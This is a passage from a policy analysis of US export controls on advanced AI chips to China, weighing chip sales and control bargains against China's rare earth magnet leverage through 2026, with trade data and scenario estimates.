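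His other example is electric cars. Tesla expanded into manufacturing in China in late 2018 and worked closely with local suppliers, including the battery maker CATL. More than 95 per cent of the parts in its Shanghai factory now come from China, and over 60 of the factory's suppliers have joined Tesla's global supply chain. Those suppliers also serve Tesla's competitors, which reportedly employ most of Tesla's early Chinese staff. Allen used the example to show that open trade can also speed up a Chinese competitor. He did not claim that export controls would have prevented any of these developments.

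In both examples, China acquired the equipment or skills to make the product itself. It could buy the machines for solar cells, and Tesla trained its suppliers. Before October 2022, foreign makers of chipmaking equipment similarly helped Chinese customers plan advanced factories and fix problems in them, and sometimes did contract research for them. Selling a finished chip transfers much less knowledge. Solar panels also have nothing like CUDA to tie buyers to their first supplier, as Albergotti noted. So the comparison shows that China will try to replace American chips, but it doesn't show that buying them would have no effect on its progress.

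Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, found that H200 sales would help Chinese companies train advanced models in the short term, but did not appear to be altering China's push to build its own AI technology. They wrote in February 2026, only weeks after the licensing rule, which is early to judge a policy meant to work over years.

### Submarines and lost revenue

Critics of the controls also argue that American companies could eventually lose their technological lead without the Chinese market, because they spend part of their Chinese revenue on research, and that Chinese competitors would gain the customers.

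Allen answered the critics by imagining that the United States let China buy as many American nuclear submarines as it wanted. He thought China would copy them as fast as possible and keep subsidising its own shipyards, since it would never expect the sales to last. The critics' reasoning implies that the sales would instead strengthen the American lead, because American shipyards would have more to spend on research and China would invest less in its own. Allen thought that what China learned would outweigh the extra American research, quite apart from the danger of a Chinese navy equipped with American submarines.

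Allen acknowledged that the submarine example was extreme, but it does show that a country can buy a product eagerly while working to replace it. Navies, however, buy few submarines and governments pay for much of their development, whereas Nvidia sells chips in volume to commercial buyers and uses its sales revenue to develop the next generation. Copying is also less of a danger with chips, because an engineer who takes apart an H200 can learn about its design but not how to manufacture it, and manufacturing is where China has struggled most. The analogy works better for chipmaking machines. In the version of the testimony on CSIS's website, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, the passage interpreting the thought experiment mentions only those machines, while the Senate text also mentions AI chips.

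Estimates of the revenue at stake depend on which sales are counted. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, has estimated that American chip companies would lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year. But ITIF modelled a complete decoupling from China, which would end sales of every kind of chip, and the existing controls are much narrower. For Nvidia alone, China made up 12.5 per cent of sales in the quarter to 27 April 2025, according to TrendForce (2025), though the H20 restriction affected the last weeks of that quarter. The company forecast sales of $45 billion for the next quarter and said the restriction would cost it about $8 billion, or some 15 per cent of what it would otherwise have sold.

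Whether such a loss lasts depends on whether Nvidia can find other buyers. Allen made this point about chipmaking equipment, quoting ASML's chief financial officer, who said the company forecasts worldwide demand and that it does not matter which country the chips are made in. Allen thinks the controls moved sales of advanced machines from China to places such as Taiwan and the United States, while China bought more of the older machines.

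AI chips have followed the same pattern while they have been scarce. In October 2025 Nvidia reported expected orders of $500 billion for its newer chips. According to IFP, a Washington think tank, Nvidia paused H200 production in early March 2026 while it waited for Beijing's approval, and used the capacity to make its next-generation Vera Rubin chips to meet American demand. This suggests that selling to China does involve a trade-off with American customers, although Nvidia has said it does not. If supply catches up with demand, however, the sales Nvidia gives up in China will be a real loss, and the argument about research spending will be stronger.

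The government also receives money from the sales. Fortune (2025) reported that in August 2025 Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, said officials had expressed an "expectation" of 15 per cent of H20 revenue but had not published a regulation. When the share rose to 25 per cent for the H200, Allen said the arrangement was arguably illegal because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. He guessed the government would call the money a fee for inspecting the chips, but it took the form of an import tariff.

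### Beijing's reluctance to buy

The day after the H200 rule appeared in January 2026, Chinese customs told its agents that the chips could not enter the country. Officials also instructed technology companies not to buy them "unless necessary". Allen offered several explanations and said he did not know which was right.

Beijing might have been refusing the H200 as a bargaining tactic. Washington had offered it after Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20, so Beijing might have hoped that another refusal would bring Blackwell chips or a larger quota. Alternatively, Huawei and SMIC might have persuaded the government to protect them from Nvidia, against the wishes of companies such as Alibaba. Allen found this second explanation plausible because Xi had favoured self-reliance even when the United States was willing to sell China almost everything. He also wondered whether Huawei had misled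 the government about how many chips it could make.

Beijing's later decisions are consistent with a compromise between these interests. It had been considering limited access since December 2025, according to Trivium China's *China thinks twice about allowing imports of advanced Nvidia chips* (2025), and by August 2026 it was letting in small numbers of chips under import licences. Officials who believed that Huawei could meet all of China's needs would have had little reason to allow these imports.

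Both sides in the American debate can find support in Beijing's hesitation. Administration officials told Albergotti that it proved their point, because a government would limit imports only if it feared they would weaken the incentive to build alternatives. That inference is reasonable, since Chinese companies left to themselves would probably buy Nvidia's chips in large numbers and keep writing software for them. But the administration's strategy also requires Beijing to allow this, and here the evidence favours Allen, because Beijing has so far admitted enough chips to ease its shortage without giving Nvidia an open market.

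The United States has lost less from the licensed sales than Allen feared, because relatively few H200s had entered mainland China by November, when Nvidia said it was no longer shipping them. He was right that Chinese companies wanted the chips, but his prediction that Nvidia would sell many has been less accurate.

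## Should chip controls be negotiable?

People who argue about bargaining with chip controls often treat three questions as one: whether a given chip is safe to sell to China, whether a government may give up a security control for an unrelated concession, and whether it may impose a control in order to trade it away. Someone who thinks the H20 is too weak to matter might still object to allowing its sale in exchange for magnets because of the precedent, while someone who thinks the chip is dangerous might accept the exchange because car factories were closing.

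Allen opposes the sales on safety grounds, arguing that the chips would relieve China's shortage of computing power and could help its military. This does not settle whether any concession could justify the sales, or whether Washington may use less sensitive controls as leverage. The Wire China interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials for a 2025 history of the controls. It quotes Allen on why the first restrictions on Huawei failed (suppliers argued that goods made abroad were not American exports), but not on whether to bargain with controls. The arguments about bargaining come from former officials and other analysts.

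### Sorting the measures of 2025

Ethane is the simplest case. *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, an article by four CSIS researchers other than Allen, describes it as a product with no clear relevance to national security. Washington restricted ethane exports to pressure Beijing and lifted the restriction once Beijing agreed to release magnets. Lifting it did not weaken U.S. security, so the only objection is to having imposed it. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a control must serve national security or a specific foreign policy aim, such as protecting human rights, and it is debatable whether getting magnets back qualifies.

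Chip-design software is a harder case, because engineers need it to lay out advanced chips and a government could have good security reasons to withhold it. But Washington restricted it in retaliation for the magnet shortage and lifted the restriction within weeks, and it is hard to think of a security reason that applied in May but not in July. According to The Wire China, the staff of the Bureau of Industry and Security, who normally write such rules, took no part in drafting this one.

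The Affiliates Rule, by contrast, had a clear security purpose because it closed a loophole in the Entity List. At Busan, the United States suspended it while China suspended its October mineral rules. This is the clearest example from 2025 of trading a security control, though the two concessions were somewhat related because China's rules included a similar provision on subsidiaries.

The H20 is the disputed case. When members of Congress asked Bessent in June whether the government would ease its chip controls, he said it had "done just the opposite" by restricting the H20. He called the H20 a "very upper-end chip", though not the highest (Export Compliance Daily, *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia’s H20 Chips to China*, 2025). A month later, Bessent and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, defended selling it to China, saying that it was not state of the art and that China might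 already have equivalent chips.

If the July description was right, the H20 was more like ethane, and Washington gave up little by releasing it. But Washington traded away a security control if its original worry about Chinese supercomputers was justified. Divyansh Kaushik of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies took that worry seriously, saying that 2,700 H20s were enough for the performance of a supercomputer, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Approvals of H20 Chips Seen as Hurting Export Control Talks*. Officials may also have changed their minds about the chip for reasons unrelated to magnets. The terms themselves are uncertain, because the later CSIS article includes H20 licences in the June bargain but CSIS's account at the time did not.

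Much of the criticism of the H20 decision was about safety rather than bargaining. Matt Pottinger, an architect of China policy in the first Trump administration, signed an open letter that called the decision a "strategic misstep" endangering the American lead in AI. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) pointed out that the government's 15 per cent share of the revenue would not address such concerns, since it does not make the chip any safer to sell.

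### The case against trading

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser when the chip controls began, told The Wire China that strong controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment "should not be up for negotiation". He argued that the most advanced AI will bring military and intelligence advantages that the United States should never surrender to a competitor. He was speaking only about technologies he considers essential, so his position does not rule out bargaining over ethane.

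Refusing to bargain over chip controls does not require Washington to keep every control forever. According to CSIS, governments traditionally adjusted a control when an adversary changed its behaviour, when new technology reduced the risk, or when a new threat appeared. By that standard, Washington could allow H20 exports because Huawei had begun to sell an equally good chip, but not because Beijing had allowed magnet exports.

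One reason to keep to this standard is that the United States cannot enforce its chip controls alone. The Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron make machines that Chinese factories need, and their governments were reluctant to give up the sales. The United States imposed its own controls first, in October 2022. Alan Estevez, who was then in charge of them, called this a "down payment" to show the allies that American companies would bear losses too. The Netherlands and Japan agreed to join in January 2023.

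Kaushik feared that the H20 decision had weakened this argument, because the Dutch and Japanese have no reason to match an American security control if Washington might soon drop it "because it gets us a better trade deal". Export Compliance Daily's *Allies Viewed as Less Willing to De-Risk From China* (2025) reported that a panellist at a Washington think tank similarly warned that European and other allies might abandon plans to reduce their dependence on China.

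These are reasonable predictions, but neither Kaushik nor CSIS names a control that an ally has dropped because of the H20. The allies' reasons for joining also complicate the argument. Kazuto Suzuki, a professor at the University of Tokyo, told The Wire China that Japan mainly wanted to keep China from developing military AI, but also accepted the lost sales to avoid conflict with the United States. Loss of trust would weaken the first motive more than the second.

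Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI plan, called the idea that the controls are meant to stop China's military from using AI "a nice lie" that people in Washington have told themselves, and said the real aim was economic competition. If so, trading the controls for economic concessions is less of a departure than Sullivan suggests. But Matt Axelrod, who oversaw enforcement of the controls under Biden, noted in discussing the 2025 talks that China had long accused the United States of using export controls for economic leverage, and that American officials had always denied it. Whatever the controls were really for, that denial is harder to believe now that two cabinet members have described one of the controls as part of a trade deal.

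The other main objection is that making concessions to get Beijing to lift a restriction encourages it to impose another. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* called the H20 reversal an implicit acknowledgement that China's coercive leverage works. After the London talks, CSIS's *London Calling* warned that both governments might be learning to hold on to every source of leverage. China kept the means to repeat the threat. Its rare earth licences last only six months and require buyers to disclose sensitive information, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Rare Earths Are the Key to Winning the China-US Trade War*.

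China did impose much wider controls within four months of the London deal, as this argument would predict. But Washington had extended the Entity List to thousands of subsidiaries less than two weeks before those controls. Beijing would also have learned from the closed car factories how much leverage its magnets gave it, even if the United States had offered nothing in return. China has also used minerals against Japan, which had not bargained with chips. It imposed export controls on Japan in January 2026, in a dispute over Taiwan, and rare earth shipments there fell by 78 per cent over the next two months, according to CSIS. Concessions may make such threats more attractive, but Beijing has other reasons to make them.

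There is better evidence that the threat affected American policy. In the summer of 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily, the analyst Sam Winter-Levy said officials were hesitating to add controls on chipmaking equipment for fear of reigniting the trade war. After Busan, CSIS found that Washington had in effect paused all export control actions that might affect China. The United States was therefore obtaining its magnets partly by holding back new rules, which are harder to count than licences for the H20. The pause was not permanent, however. In November 2026, days after both sides had renewed the truce, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres.

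### The case for buying time

The argument for negotiating over chip controls starts with the magnet shortage of May and June 2025. Several US factories had suspended operations because they lacked magnets, according to gCaptain. If the US government refused to bargain, it would have to accept factory closures until it found other suppliers.

Replacing Chinese rare earths would take the United States years. In 2025 it produced 8,900 tons of rare earth compounds and metals, the most in decades but only a third of what it used, according to CSIS's *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later*. China supplied 71 per cent of the imports. The US government has committed more than $7.3 billion to mines, refineries and magnet factories, including $400 million for a stake in MP Materials. It has also guaranteed a minimum price for that company's output. But CSIS expected these projects to meet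 much of the military's demand only by the end of the decade, and was unsure whether they would ever meet commercial demand.

If the H20 was as modest as Bessent and Sacks said, allowing China to buy a limited number may have been a reasonable concession to keep factories open while the new supply was being built. The case would be stronger if the chips were part of the deal and Washington had nothing less important to offer. But Washington had lesser concessions available, since ethane, software and student visas were already part of the London talks. Magnet exports to the United States had also begun to recover in June, before Nvidia announced the H20 licences.

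The best defence of controls imposed for leverage, such as withholding ethane, is that a government can lift them in a bargain without loosening its security controls. But when Washington briefly restricted design software, Beijing responded by moving funding to Chinese developers, and CSIS reports that the effort continued after Washington lifted the restriction. Restricting ethane carries less of this risk, but both kinds of restriction make it easier for other governments to believe that American controls are really about trade.

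It also matters which controls the United States gives up, because it can restore the Affiliates Rule when the suspension ends but cannot retrieve chips that have already reached Chinese data centres. Manufacturers will also keep needing new magnets. Jack Herndon defended the exchange of suspended rules in *The Rare Earth Pause*, a November 2025 assessment for Taiwan's Prospect Foundation. He thought a one-year truce would give the United States the time it needed to weaken China's leverage, and that by November 2026 a cut-off would not "hit anywhere near as hard".

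That was too optimistic. Replacing China's supply takes five years or more, so one year was not enough, and Washington still wanted more time when the truce came up for renewal. The argument for making concessions to gain time may still be right, but Washington would have to make them several times, and Beijing could demand more at each renewal.

### Imports after the truce

In November 2026, Gracelin Baskaran and Max Martin of CSIS found that US rare earth imports were still nearly 75 per cent below their pre-restriction level a year after Busan. Newsroom America (2026) reported the figure without giving the baseline months or saying whether it measures weight or value and whether it includes magnets. These details matter because magnet shipments have fallen much less.

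| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| China's magnet exports to all countries, six months after Busan | About a quarter above the usual level |
| Magnets to the US, year to April 2026 | 22 per cent below the previous year |
| Magnets to the US, January to mid-2026 | 20 per cent below the 2022–2024 average |
| Magnets to the US, August 2026 | 13 per cent below August 2025 |
| Yttrium to the US, April to December 2025 | 17 tons, against 333 tons in the eight months before the controls |

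The figures for all countries come from Global Trade Alert, which monitors trade policy. It also found that China had sent the United States fewer magnets in those six months than in the same period of any of the previous four years. The other figures come, in order, from the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Chinese Customs Data Reveal Deeper US Dependence on Chinese Rare Earths*, Semafor's *Chinese magnet shipments to US fall despite trade truce* (2026), MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026) and CSIS.

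The 75 per cent figure therefore probably refers mainly to the metals and their compounds rather than to magnets. Before the restrictions, the United States imported only trace amounts of dysprosium and terbium as raw materials, because most of what it used arrived inside finished magnets and other products. But small amounts can still matter. Aircraft engine makers use yttrium in coatings that keep parts from melting, and some have rationed it and warned that they might have to pause production.

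Data conflict on China's worldwide exports of individual metals. Pakistan Today's *Trump, Xi to weigh rare earth truce extension* (2026) reported that exports of yttrium, dysprosium and terbium had fallen by about half since April 2025, while Global Trade Alert found dysprosium shipments after Busan at almost five times their usual level. The periods differ, but not by enough to explain the gap, so the figures probably cover different products.

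The gap between China's magnet exports to the world and to the United States is better established, and it suggests that the truce was hard to enforce. In November 2025 magnet shipments to Europe were 60 per cent higher than a year earlier, while those to the United States were 11 per cent lower. China could resume exports in general, as it had promised, while American buyers received less than before. Some of the difference may come from American tariffs, which make Chinese magnets more expensive, or from companies that found other suppliers. But CSIS blames selective Chinese controls, which it says have hit the United States and Japan hardest.

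Washington has had trouble even getting China to agree on what it promised. After the Beijing summit in May 2026, the White House dropped its claim that China would in effect remove its mineral controls and said only that China would address shortages of certain metals, according to Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *China’s rare earth export controls show little sign of easing*. Fulco reported for Radio Free Europe that the September summit made no headway on the issue. Threatening to revoke chip licences would also do little to enforce China's promises, because Beijing has itself been keeping most of the licensed H200s out.

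None of this shows that the United States would have done better by refusing to bargain. China sent the United States about 46 tonnes of magnets in May 2025, at the height of the dispute, and 512 tonnes in August 2026. Without a deal, shipments might have stayed near the May level, or China might have resumed them anyway to keep its customers. The effect of the chips also can't be isolated from the import data, because the two governments traded concessions on tariffs, visas, software and the Affiliates Rule too.

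### Limiting controls on both sides

The CSIS researchers who criticised the trades of 2025 propose that the United States stop using export controls as economic weapons and use them only to protect military advantages and keep sensitive goods from dangerous buyers. Washington would then negotiate with Beijing over how both countries use such controls, instead of exchanging chips for magnets. The talks would cover standards for restricting products, blacklisting companies and removing them from the list, checking who uses the goods, and applying national rules to companies abroad.

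This would let the two governments negotiate about controls without trading them away. It might also address delays, which can restrict trade as effectively as a ban. American officials cause delays too. In a March 2026 CSIS survey, more than half of the chip and technology companies said their licence reviews took more than 180 days on average. A shared deadline for licence decisions would be easier to check than a promise to supply magnets.

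But the two governments would have to agree on what counts as security. Missiles use rare earth magnets to steer, so China could defend its licensing on the same grounds that the United States uses for AI chips, and each could keep the controls that hurt the other most. CSIS admits that the talks might be "arduous and frustrating". It also wants Washington to restrict technology together with small groups of allies, because the Wassenaar Arrangement includes Russia and takes an average of three years to agree on new controls. The Arrangement is the 42-country body that coordinates controls on goods with military uses.

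### Transactional or strictly enforced controls

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, estimates how two American policies would change the gap between the computing power installed in the United States and all that Chinese companies can use, including what they rent abroad. A transactional policy would let Chinese companies rent American computing power through large US cloud providers. Strict enforcement would restrict that access, stop smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences.

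| Policy | US lead in 2030 if China's chip production grows slowly | US lead in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement gives the United States a larger lead than a transactional policy does, whether China's production grows quickly or slowly. But that advantage could disappear if the policy itself determines how fast production grows. Jensen Huang and others argue that tighter controls speed up China's production. If strict enforcement led to fast growth and a transactional policy led to slow growth, the American lead would be fivefold in both cases, and the United States would have given up the revenue without gaining a larger lead. If Beijing builds as fast as it can under either policy, which is closer to Allen's view, strict enforcement clearly gives the United States the larger lead.

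The value of that lead depends on how AI develops. Rhodium describes a dispute over whether the first country with AI systems that can build their own successors would gain a decisive advantage. If it would, and soon, even a few years' supply of magnets would be a poor trade for computing power. If the effects are gradual, giving up some computing power to gain time would be less risky for the United States.

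Rhodium thinks Washington will probably not commit to either policy, because it fears Chinese retaliation and influence over technology policy keeps shifting within the White House. Meanwhile, China would continue to replace American chips. Both policies depend on closing the same enforcement gaps, since Chinese companies have little reason to bargain for computing power they can smuggle or rent without permission.
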